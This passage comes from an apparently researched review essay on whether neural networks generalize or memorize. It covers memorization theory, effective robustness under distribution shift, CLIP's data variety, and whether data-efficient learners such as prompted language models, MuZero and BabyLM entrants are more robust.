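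The charge is worth testing only if it means that performance falls as cases become less similar to the training data, by a measure of similarity that the critic chooses before seeing the results. Chollet's looser standard, moving between known points along the manifold of natural data, has no such measure for text. One crude measure is the number of GitHub projects in a programming language, and GPT-5.4's scores as an agent did not fall as that number fell. A critic could instead measure whether the method of solution is familiar. By that measure, all 80 problems were close to the training data, and the result shows only that a model can apply known methods in an unfamiliar programming language. It doesn't show whether a model can find a method nobody has used, which unsolved problems can test.

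### Why an accurate learner has to memorize

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman proved that the most accurate learner sometimes has to memorize. Memorization is therefore not always a defect, though all of these charges treat it as one. His argument concerns data with a long tail, where a large share of cases belong to types that are each very rare.

Suppose the chain has 100,000 photographs of fruit. In them, 30,000 varieties appear once, 6,000 appear twice, and the rest appear more often. We can estimate the chance that the next photograph will show a variety that has appeared once by removing each photograph in turn and treating it as the new one. The removed photograph's variety appears once among the others if it appeared exactly twice in the full set, which is true of 2 × 6,000 = 12,000 photographs. The chance is therefore about 12%.

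A learner that ignores one-off photographs, on the grounds that a single example could be a labelling mistake, gives up the chance to be right on that 12%. Feldman's theorem puts this in general form. Compared with the best possible learner, the expected extra error is at least

τ × (number of one-off cases the learner fails to fit)

where τ is how common a type is on average, given that it appeared once. Here τ is 0.12/30,000, or one in 250,000. If there were no long tail, nearly all the one-off photographs would be mistakes, τ would be close to zero, and ignoring them would cost almost nothing. The learner cannot tell from a single photograph whether it shows a mistake or a rare variety. When the tail is long, it does best to memorize both.

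In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang (2020) looked for this effect in real networks. They counted a picture as memorized if networks usually labelled it correctly when it was in the training set and incorrectly when it was not. Removing such pictures from the training set lowered accuracy on new pictures more than removing the same number at random. A memorized picture often helped networks label one or two new pictures that closely resembled it.

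This explains how Zhang and colleagues' networks could fit random labels yet do well on real ones. It also means that evidence of memorization doesn't show that a model fails to generalize. A fluent English speaker has memorized "went" and "bought" but can also form the past tense of a newly invented verb.

The theorem supports the cost view less than it may seem to, because it concerns new cases from the same source and assumes that knowing one rare type does not help with another. In the example, removing a photograph of a variety that appeared once leaves no other photograph of that variety. There are 30,000 such photographs, so about 30% of new photographs will show a variety that the chain has never photographed. Memorization does not help with these, so the network needs a rule that covers varieties missing from its training data.

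### How much a model can store

A model that only stored its training data would need enough capacity to hold it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured this capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained small models, with up to about 20 million weights, on random strings. These strings contain no pattern to learn, so the models could predict them better than chance only by storing them. The amount stored rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

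At that rate, a model with 100 billion weights can hold 360 billion bits, or 45 gigabytes. If its developers train it on 10 trillion tokens, it has room for 0.036 bits per token. Even well-compressed text takes about 2 bits per token, so the model could store less than 2% of its training data. Morris and colleagues tested much smaller models, but this estimate would have to be more than fifty times too low for the whole training set to fit.

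The researchers then trained models on real text. With little data, the models stored much of it. Once the data exceeded their capacity, they stored less about each example and began to perform better on new text. A model at capacity can reduce its errors further only by learning patterns that many examples share. Vast data therefore tends to make a model rely less on memorization, though critics often infer the opposite. The shared patterns may still be shortcuts.

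A model that can store only a small part of its training data can still easily memorize a benchmark, especially one that people have copied widely online. The answers to GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, for example, would fit in a few kilobytes.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and differed from one question to the next. For arithmetic and simple algebra, the most influential documents rarely contained the answer or the intermediate results. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of the same type, and they often showed how to do that type of problem, for example in a worked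 solution or code for calculating the slope of a line.

So these models mostly recalled facts and worked out sums, which is roughly what one would want. The estimates are approximate because nobody can retrain a large model without each document in turn, and they cover only 5 million documents, a small sample of the pretraining data. The problems were also easy. A model can learn a procedure in this way only if people have written it down, so the finding is consistent with the criticism that models only apply known methods to new numbers.

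## How to tell whether more data closes the gap under distribution shift

The no-repair claim is that adding data will not cure a network's weakness outside its training distribution. Training a network on more data usually raises its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, but it also raises accuracy on ordinary test data. The network may still lose almost as much accuracy as before on pictures from a new source. To test the claim, researchers therefore needed a measure that separates a reduction in this loss from a general rise in accuracy.

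### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, explain the problem with two imaginary models. One scores 80% on ordinary test data and 75% under a shift. The other scores 90% and 76%. The second model has the higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first. To compare them fairly, a tester has to know what OOD accuracy to expect from a model with a given in-distribution (ID) accuracy.

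The tester finds this out by measuring many models trained on the same distribution. Each model takes both tests and becomes a point on a graph, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical one. If the points lie close to a line, the tester fits that line and calls its height β. A new model's effective robustness is its vertical distance above the line:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

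In an invented example, the line predicts 64% OOD accuracy for a model with 76% ID accuracy. A new model with 76% ID accuracy scores 70% under the shift, so its effective robustness is 6 points and it has closed half of the 12-point gap. Another model scores 86% ID and 75% OOD, which is on the line. It is more accurate under the shift than the first model, but its effective robustness is zero.

Effective robustness can also rise because ID accuracy has fallen. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained to withstand deliberately altered pictures. On one set of video frames, these networks were on average 6.7 points above the line. But for ResNet-50 networks, the training had lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points. A change is useful only if it raises both effective robustness and OOD accuracy.

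### The rebuilt ImageNet test

Researchers found such lines while investigating a different problem. By 2019, developers had tuned image networks against the same ImageNet test pictures for almost ten years, so the scores might have reflected a fit to those particular pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating the procedure used to build the original test set. They took 10,000 new pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied much of ImageNet, chose uploads from a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels. They also built a new test set of 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10.

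Every model did worse on the new pictures. The drop was 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR10, while chance could explain only about one point. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. If familiarity with the old test pictures were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, since their developers had had the longest time to tune them. In fact the more accurate models tended to lose less. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and on ImageNet their scores closely followed

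new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in percent. For an old accuracy of 76%, this gives about 64%, as in the invented example.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidate pictures, the models scored almost exactly as they had originally. People do about equally well on both ImageNet sets, but the difference between the sets lowered the networks' scores by more than 11 points.

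### Why more of the same data leaves a model on the line

Taori and colleagues extended the comparison to 204 ImageNet models. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended it to more than 3,000 models, on tasks that included satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. When plotted by accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data, the models often fell very close to a straight line. On a rebuilt CIFAR10 test, even methods much older than deep learning fell on the same line as modern networks.

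Miller and colleagues also trained models on random samples of 1% to 80% of CIFAR10's training images, and Taori and colleagues cut ImageNet's training set to as little as 1/32 of its size. With more data, the models moved up the line but not above it. By the ImageNet formula, a model that improves from 76% to 86% on the old test improves from 64% to 75% on the new one, so the gap between its two scores shrinks by only about one point.

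Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why this might happen. Suppose each picture is a long list of measurements, and two classes of picture have different averages, with random noise around them. A linear rule gives each measurement a weight, adds up the results and classifies the picture by the sign of the total. Its accuracy depends only on z, the distance between a class average and the rule's boundary, measured in standard deviations of the noise.

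Now suppose a shift multiplies the difference between the classes by α and the noise by γ, and also moves the averages in a random direction. When there are very many measurements, a random direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the one the rule uses, so this movement hardly matters to the rule. What remains is

z under the shift ≈ (α/γ) × z before the shift

If α/γ is 0.7, a rule with z = 2 falls from 97.7% to 91.9% accuracy, and a rule with z = 1 falls from 84.1% to 75.8%. More training data can raise the z a rule starts with, but it cannot change α/γ, which is a property of the shift. Because α/γ is the same for every rule, researchers usually convert accuracies to a scale like z before they fit the line. The real points lie closer to a straight line on that scale.

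In this model, the random movement is irrelevant only if the network has no information about its direction. Data from another source may contain that information, and the network could then get above the line by choosing a rule that uses it.

Under some shifts, ID and OOD accuracy have no linear relationship. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from another hospital. Among networks with an ID accuracy of 95%, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can even make the line slope downwards, so that models with better ID accuracy do worse under the shift. In such cases, testers can't rely on ID accuracy to predict OOD accuracy and have to measure OOD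 accuracy directly.

### CLIP and varied training data

Until 2021, few networks scored far above the line on the rebuilt ImageNet test. Taori and colleagues found that the only change that helped on several natural shifts was training on larger and more varied datasets. On shifts of this kind, the gain was typically one or two points, and it was unreliable. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million images from Google, one scored 1.1 points above the line and the other 0.2 points below it.

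CLIP, a network from OpenAI, did much better. It learned to match 400 million pictures from the internet to their captions. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the best match, so it needs no training on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under seven natural shifts by up to 75%. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, CLIP's accuracy fell by about 6 points, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models.

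The researchers then trained a final layer for CLIP on ImageNet's own pictures. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but its average accuracy under the seven shifts fell slightly. Of the shifted sets, only the rebuilt ImageNet test showed a clear gain, and its pictures came from nearly the same source as ImageNet's. OpenAI's summary of the work, *CLIP*, compares a network trained this way to a student who revises only from past exam papers.

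CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which difference made it robust. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one network on the text and another on the usual category labels. Both networks followed the same line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy under distribution shift, so learning from language was not what made CLIP robust.

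Fang and colleagues also trained networks on about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures, which were more varied than ImageNet. A network that made very little use of the captions rose above the ImageNet line almost as far as one trained with CLIP's method. Neither that method nor the wording of CLIP's prompts explained the rise, and the earlier experiments with smaller samples had already given evidence that the volume of data didn't either. The researchers concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from the source of its pictures, and in particular from their variety. This is what we would expect if Amodei's version of the cost view is right.

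### Whether CLIP had already seen such pictures

Varied training data could help in two ways. The network might learn to recognize a banana by features that hold across many kinds of picture, or the training set might already include the kind of picture that the tester thinks is new. For instance, a set of 400 million pictures from the internet includes many drawings, and several of the shifted tests consist of drawings.

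In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) started with LAION, a public collection similar to CLIP's training data, and deleted 8.3 million pictures that resembled a test set of sketches more closely than anything in ImageNet did. A CLIP network trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2% without the deletions. That was still about 30 points above the ImageNet line, which predicted only about 14% for a network with the same ID accuracy.

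The deletion removed only the pictures most like the test set, so the repair may be less broad than it looks. If a test picture was a sketch of a dog, the deletion removed very similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals, from which the network could still learn how sketches depict things.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) therefore removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as photographs, renditions (drawings, paintings and other stylized images) or unclear cases. They trained a classifier on these labels and used it to extract 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. The collection used in the previous year's experiment had still contained at least 11 million renditions. The team then trained CLIP networks on datasets of equal size that mixed photographs and renditions in different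 proportions.

| Training set of 57 million pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing some of the photographs more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by about one point. The random sample did almost as well, although only an estimated 8% to 14% of its images were clearly renditions.

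The team repeated the comparison with smaller training sets, down to 4 million pictures. At every size, the network trained only on photographs was about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as a network trained on a random sample. Increasing the number of photographs fourteenfold therefore barely reduced its relative disadvantage. This is some of the best evidence for the no-repair claim, if the claim is about more data from the same source.

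### Comparison with people

The texture experiment described earlier showed that image networks and people rely on different cues. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 90 people with networks trained on between a million and a billion images, testing both on distorted and restyled pictures. On most of the test sets, the best networks were more accurate than the people, who saw each picture only briefly. People and networks still tended to make mistakes on different pictures, though in many cases the difference was smaller for networks trained on more data.

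In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) examined whether people owe their robustness to years of seeing things in fog, at dusk and out of the corner of an eye. They tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and found that the four- to six-year-olds already coped with distorted pictures better than networks trained on ImageNet. They also estimated how many images children of each age had seen, and concluded that children need relatively little visual experience to become robust.

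For this skill, the two experiments support the view that needing vast data only makes a system expensive to train, since the networks reached human accuracy but needed far more data to do it. However, the billion internet pictures used to train some networks may have included many blurred and faded ones, in which case some of those networks' success came from training on similar images.

Part of the children's advantage may come from how their vision develops. Newborns see blurred shapes and little colour, and what they see sharpens over time. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) describes networks trained on videos of objects in a similar progression, from faded to full colour and from blurred to sharp, with frames that followed one another smoothly, as they do for an infant. Each of these features made the networks more robust to corrupted pictures. *Adopting a human developmental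 visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) also reports that training modelled on human development makes networks more robust and more reliant on shape. A plausible reason is that blurred pictures have little texture, so a network that starts with them has to use shape.

If so, the order and quality of a learner's data may matter as well as its variety. But success on corrupted pictures is weak evidence of success on natural shifts. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between models' effective robustness to artificial corruptions and their effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test.

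People also make better use of a single example. In a small experiment in the CLIP paper, five people sorted photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds. They averaged 54% with no examples and 76% after seeing one photograph of each breed, but a second photograph did not improve their score. CLIP scored 93.5% with no examples, presumably because its training data included these breeds. But when the researchers gave CLIP a few labelled examples by the standard method, its performance on classification tasks fell at first. The CLIP paper suggests that the method made poor use of what the network had already learned.

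### Why one shifted test set can mislead

Results on a single shifted test set may reflect a peculiarity of that set. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 network got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among better models, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Someone judging by ImageNet-A alone would have concluded that networks could not handle distribution shift, and soon afterwards that the problem was disappearing. On shifted sets not built from one network's mistakes, accuracy dropped less to begin with and improved more slowly.

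Language models have the same problem. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on language inference, the task that HANS tests. They used at most 128 examples from one dataset, then tested the models on that dataset and seven others. These results are for the largest model in each family, fine-tuned on the SNLI dataset. Guessing would score 50% on every test.

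| Test set | OPT, 30 billion weights | OLMo2, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

A tester who used only SciTail, which has sentences from science questions, would rate OPT as more robust than OLMo2 by 16 points. With only PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words, the tester would rate OLMo2 higher by 20 points and might decide that OPT had learned nothing useful. With only MNLI, the tester would see little difference between the two models.

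Boglioni and colleagues also checked whether robustness on one test correlates with robustness on another. They measured a model's accuracy on every test at intervals during fine-tuning. They then used its ID accuracy to predict its accuracy on each shifted test and recorded how far the actual accuracy was above or below the prediction, which is much the same idea as effective robustness. If a model had a single underlying ability to generalize, it should tend to beat the predictions on several tests at the same time.

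There was no consistent pattern. Results on the same two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and the correlation did not become stronger in larger models. This counts against treating "generalizes poorly" as a single trait that one number could measure, as both sides of the dispute sometimes do. But the experiment covered only one task and compared stages of the same training runs, so it leaves open whether some finished models are generally more robust than others, as CLIP was on natural image shifts.

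### What volume and variety each repair

The claim that more data can't repair the gap is false if it means that no additional data can help. Adding renditions to the training data raised one network's accuracy on renditions from 18% to 42%. The claim is roughly true of more data from the same source when models' accuracy on shifted data rises linearly with their accuracy on the original distribution. In those cases, the extra data improves accuracy on both, but most of the gap remains.

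Even when a large volume of data from one source does not close a gap, it can reduce how much data from another source is needed to close it later. Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions in stages to training sets with different numbers of photographs. Networks trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. They had evidently learned something about objects from the photographs that carried over to renditions, though it was of limited use until they had also trained on some renditions.

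Even a very varied training set leaves out some kinds of data. CLIP scored only 88% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits that people read with 99.75% accuracy. The researchers searched its 400 million training pictures and found almost none that looked like these digits. They wrote that CLIP does little about brittle generalization and "tries to circumvent the problem" by training on so much data that nothing will be out of distribution. That judgement is a little harsh. Guessing would have scored about 10%, so CLIP had clearly transferred a good deal from printed text and other pictures, although a simple linear method trained on the digits themselves did better than CLIP.

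These experiments mostly show that added data helps with the kinds of input it covers, but they don't fairly test whether it can also help with new kinds. The 2024 experiment used only two kinds of picture, so it could not show whether a network trained on dozens of styles would recognize a banana in a style it had never seen.

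## How to compare data-efficient and data-hungry learners

The shared-cause claim implies that if two learners are equally accurate on familiar cases, the one that needed less data should do better on unfamiliar ones. To test this, researchers need learners that differ in sample efficiency but have the same in-distribution (ID) accuracy. If both learners were instead given the same amount of data, the more efficient one would reach higher ID accuracy, which usually brings higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy whether or not the claim is true.

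Suppose the supermarket chain compares two networks. Network A scores 90% on shop photographs after training on 1,000 of them, and 74% at the street market. Network B scores 89% in the shops and 70% at the market after 8,000 photographs, and 93% and 76% after 16,000. Since 90% is a quarter of the way from 89% to 93%, the chain estimates by interpolation that B would reach 90% in the shops with about 10,000 photographs and would then score about 71.5% at the market. A needs about a tenth of the data to reach 90%, and its effective robustness is about 2.5 points higher than B's.

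### Fine-tuned language models

In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for language models. They had reason to expect a link between data efficiency and robustness, because a model trained on fewer examples has fewer chances to learn the quirks of the dataset they come from. In the SNLI dataset, for example, the word "cat" happens to indicate that two sentences contradict each other. A model that never sees the word while training on SNLI can't learn this shortcut.

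They used 14 datasets covering three tasks: language inference, sentiment analysis (judging whether a review is positive or negative), and finding the answer to a question in a passage. They fine-tuned models on samples of different sizes from one dataset, then tested them on that dataset and on others for the same task. They searched again for the best training settings at each sample size.

The researchers raised sample efficiency in three ways. They fine-tuned some models through prompts. For example, a model judged a film review by filling the blank in a sentence such as "This movie is ___" instead of using a new output layer. They also compared five sizes of BERT, from 2 layers to 24, and versions of RoBERTa, a similar model, pretrained on 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens. The table gives the effect of each change on average effective robustness.

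| Change that raised sample efficiency | Language inference | Sentiment analysis | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning through prompts | Higher, with few examples | Higher, with few examples | Not tested |
| Larger model | About the same | Higher | About the same |
| More pretraining text | Higher | Higher | About the same |

Prompts helped only when the model had few training examples. Ordinary fine-tuning matched prompting in both efficiency and robustness after about 1,000 examples for language inference and 130 for sentiment analysis.

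Results on single test sets often differed from the average. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on SST-2, which consists of single sentences from film reviews, and tested them on whole reviews from IMDb. Larger models scored higher than small ones on SST-2 but no higher on IMDb, so they were less robust, falling further below the IMDb accuracy that their SST-2 accuracy predicted. The IMDb reviews were much longer than anything in the fine-tuning data, and larger models handled the extra length no better than small ones.

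Liu and colleagues concluded that efficiency and robustness are different axes of improvement, but their table supports the shared-cause claim slightly more than that conclusion suggests. Average robustness rose in five of the eight combinations they tested and did not clearly fall in any. If the two properties were unrelated, we would expect some falls as well. But a larger model or more pretraining may improve both properties for separate reasons. For example, more pretraining text covers more kinds of writing, which could help the model on a new source regardless of how quickly it learns.

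The pretraining results also show why it matters how one counts data. The version of RoBERTa with the most pretraining had used 100 times as much text as the version with the least, so it had the worst total sample efficiency. But it needed the fewest examples to learn each new task, and it was more robust on two of the three tasks. For these models, more total data went with better marginal efficiency and, on average, equal or better generalization, as the cost view would predict.

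Liu and colleagues also tested models that had received only a prompt and no examples of the task. Their accuracy on other datasets was no higher than expected from their ID accuracy, and sometimes lower. These models could not have learned any quirks of the training dataset, so avoiding those quirks was not enough to make them unusually robust.

Prompts seem to help partly by preserving what a model learned in pretraining. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) tested fine-tuning through prompts against attacks that swap words for near-synonyms or misspell them. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a RoBERTa model scored 80.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 82.0% after fine-tuning through prompts. Under one of the attacks, the scores fell to 28.2% and 42.9%. The prompted model also needed fewer examples to reach a given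 accuracy. On five sentiment datasets from other sources, prompts improved robustness by 2%.

Raman and colleagues then looked for the reason and found that, without pretraining, the two methods were about equally robust. Adding new random weights to the prompted model made it much less robust, while replacing sensible answer words with arbitrary ones such as "jack" and "jill" made little difference. Ordinary fine-tuning adds an output layer with random weights, which has to be trained from scratch on a small dataset. That layer plausibly makes the model need more examples and makes it less robust, so the two problems seem to share a cause here. But that cause is specific to one method of fine-tuning, and the remedy was to make better use of pretraining, the stage that uses the most data.

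These experiments used models that are small by present standards. The largest BERT had about 340 million weights, and Liu and colleagues tried one much larger model but did not fine-tune it. The experiments tested models on understanding text, but not on writing it or on in-context learning. They measured efficiency in fine-tuning, whereas the dispute is usually about the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

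### Agents that play generated games

Reinforcement learning allows a similar comparison. Karl Cobbe and colleagues designed Procgen, a collection of 16 Atari-like games, to test whether agents can handle levels they have not played. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) used Procgen to study MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learns to predict the results of its actions and plans with those predictions.

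The researchers compared MuZero with a version without planning, which they called the Q-learning agent. They also gave MuZero a second training goal that needed no rewards, such as reconstructing the picture on the screen. This is a form of self-supervision, in which the learner gets its training signal from its observations. All agents trained on 500 levels of each game, for 30 million frames. The researchers then trained agents on 10 or 45 simulated robot-arm tasks from a collection called Meta-World and tested them on tasks they had not trained on.

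| Agent | Score on new Procgen levels (maximum 1) | Success on new robot tasks after training on 10 | Success on new robot tasks after training on 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no planning | 0.36 | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| MuZero | 0.50 | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| MuZero with picture reconstruction | 0.57 | 25.0% | 18.5% |

On Procgen, agents that needed less data also generalized better. MuZero slightly outscored the best earlier methods, which had trained on 200 million frames. Another kind of self-supervision, in which the agent judges whether one frame could follow from another, raised MuZero's score to 0.63 and let it match its usual final score after only 10 million frames. When Anand and colleagues compared agents with equal scores on the training levels, those with self-supervision generally did better on new levels. This is some of the clearest evidence for the shared-cause claim.

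But the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so a defender of the cost view could count them as in-distribution. The robot tasks were a larger change, since an agent might have to push an object after learning only to pick things up. Self-supervision made almost no difference on these tasks, and it did not help agents learn them faster with further training. It therefore improved both data efficiency and generalization on Procgen but neither on the new robot tasks, which is compatible with a common cause that works only for some kinds of novelty. Planning did help on new robot tasks, but the planning agent had also done better on the training tasks, so the agents being compared were not equally skilled to begin with.

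More recent work shows that two agents can be about equally data-efficient but differ in robustness. *VIGOR* (2026) describes additions to TD-MPC2, another planning agent, that made it robust to visual distractions it had not seen in training. The new agent learned almost as quickly as the original. Developers may therefore be able to make an agent more robust without changing how much data it needs.

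### Language models with a fixed amount of text

The BabyLM Challenge is a contest to train the best language model on no more words than a child might hear or read. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first round, held in 2023. Entrants could train repeatedly on either 10 million or 100 million words, mostly transcribed speech. The tests covered grammar, performance on language tasks after fine-tuning, and inductive bias. The winning models, which used an improved version of BERT's design, outperformed Llama 2, which was trained on trillions of words.

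This shows that a model can do well on such tests with a tiny fraction of the usual text, but not that data-efficient models generalize better. The contest ranks models by their scores and does not compare models with equal in-distribution accuracy. The winners and Llama 2 also learned from different sources, so a text that is in-distribution for one may be out-of-distribution for the other. Llama 2 also has many abilities that these tests do not measure.

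Later rounds tried other ways of making learning more like a child's. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), no entry that learned from both pictures and text beat the organizers' baselines, and no entry that learned through interaction beat the best text-only models. A technical change did better. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner for language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words and adjusted which words to hide as it trained.

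AI companies have their own reason to care about data efficiency. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that the amount of text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold each year. They asked how good a model could become with only 200 million tokens and unlimited computing. Repeating the text many times, or making the network much larger, eventually made the model worse on new text because it fit its training examples too closely.

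The remedy was stronger regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. The researchers used weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero throughout training, and found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Five models of 1.4 billion weights each did as well as the standard method would have done with 3.75 times as much text. The researchers estimated that with unlimited computing this figure would rise to at most 5.17 times.

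The savings carried over to other tests. Kim and colleagues chose their methods before trying three benchmarks of science questions and everyday physical reasoning, on which their best set of models beat the best model without strong regularization by an average of 9%. They also continued pretraining an existing model on mathematical text. Eight copies trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests with their predictions combined, compared with 39.2% for a single copy trained in the ordinary way on all 73 billion tokens.

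These gains show that the efficient models improved on more than web text. But a model that predicts text better usually does better on benchmarks too, so testing whether the efficient models are also more robust requires comparing them with data-hungry models that predict text equally well. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) provide results for a rough comparison in *q0*. They trained models of 1.8 billion weights on 100 million tokens, saved hundreds of versions along the way and combined their predictions. On new text from the same source, the combination did as well as an ordinary model trained on 12.9 times as much data. On the same three benchmarks, it did as well as one trained on 16 times as much.

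If data efficiency brought no extra robustness, the two figures should be about equal. The higher figure on the benchmarks suggests that the efficient learner was slightly better at answering questions than a data-hungry learner equally good at predicting web text. But the difference amounts to only about one percentage point of accuracy, which is also about the standard error on each benchmark, so it may be due to chance.

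Other 2026 projects trained models on damaged text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a small model repeatedly on 75 million tokens, and its predictions of new text began to worsen after 16 passes. Replacing 15% of the input words with random ones delayed this decline and improved the predictions. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid randomly chosen words, which helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text, even when combined with strong weight decay. They proved, for a simplified model, that hiding words makes a learner rely less on details peculiar to one training example and more on patterns that recur.

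Xu and colleagues also found that the method often helped most in predicting an ordinary word, such as "and", after something unusual, such as a rare name, a mixture of scripts or garbled web text. This is a small sign that a method that saves data also helps with unfamiliar input. Their benchmark results are weaker evidence. The largest gain was on BoolQ, where the model's score rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing would score 50%.

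Diffusion language models, which learn to reconstruct text from many damaged versions of it, gave similar results. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that these models overtake ordinary ones when both train repeatedly on limited text. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the advantage to randomly removing words, and reports that ordinary models can match it with suitable regularization.

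All these methods need less data largely because they reduce memorization, and their success is mostly measured on new text from the training source. They may not remove shortcuts like word overlap and hospital markers, because these are general rules rather than memorized examples and also work on new cases from the same source.

### The common-cause hypothesis

Learning theory leaves room for a common cause, since a good prior can improve both properties. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove this for a preference for rules that use few features. Suppose the chain describes each photograph by n yes-or-no features, and a learner considers only rules that use k of them. There are at most n^k ways to choose the features, and 2^(2^k) possible rules for each choice. The bound for finite sets of rules then says that a sufficient number of examples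 is

m ≥ (k ln n + 2^k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With 1,000 features and ε = δ = 0.01, this gives about 3,100 examples for rules that use three features and about 78,000 for rules that use ten.

The same preference for rules that use few features also helps at the market, because such rules have fewer ways to go wrong when the setting changes. Whether the learned rule and the true rule disagree about a photograph depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features occur in the same combinations and proportions at the market as in the shops, the two rules disagree equally often in both places, even if everything else about the photographs changes.

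The theorem's guarantee depends on the condition about matching features. The rule "purple tray means organic" also uses a single feature, so a preference for few features doesn't favor the sticker over the tray. When the market uses other trays, the features no longer match and the guarantee doesn't apply. So the theorem supports a common cause only where the simple rule is also the right one. Yang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments showed how a preference for short rules can go wrong.

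Gwern's proposal for very oversized networks is a more ambitious version of the hypothesis. Gwern suggests that people forget most of what they read for the same reason that they generalize well, and that networks remember so much because training has led them to a worse solution. An oversized network would perform poorly until late in training and store little of its data, but after training it would resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. Gwern thinks the proposal is unlikely to be right overall, but very important if it is.

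The work on fixed data partly follows this approach. Kim and colleagues' best models were oversized and heavily regularized, and Mandal and colleagues repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Both methods reduced the amount of data needed. But in Kim and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of size grew smoothly and was levelling off. They estimate that a single, infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of only 2.3, and they report no sudden leap of the kind Gwern expects. However, their largest models had 1.4 billion weights, while Gwern has in mind models with several trillion, trained with much higher learning rates. The results give the proposal little support but don't refute it.

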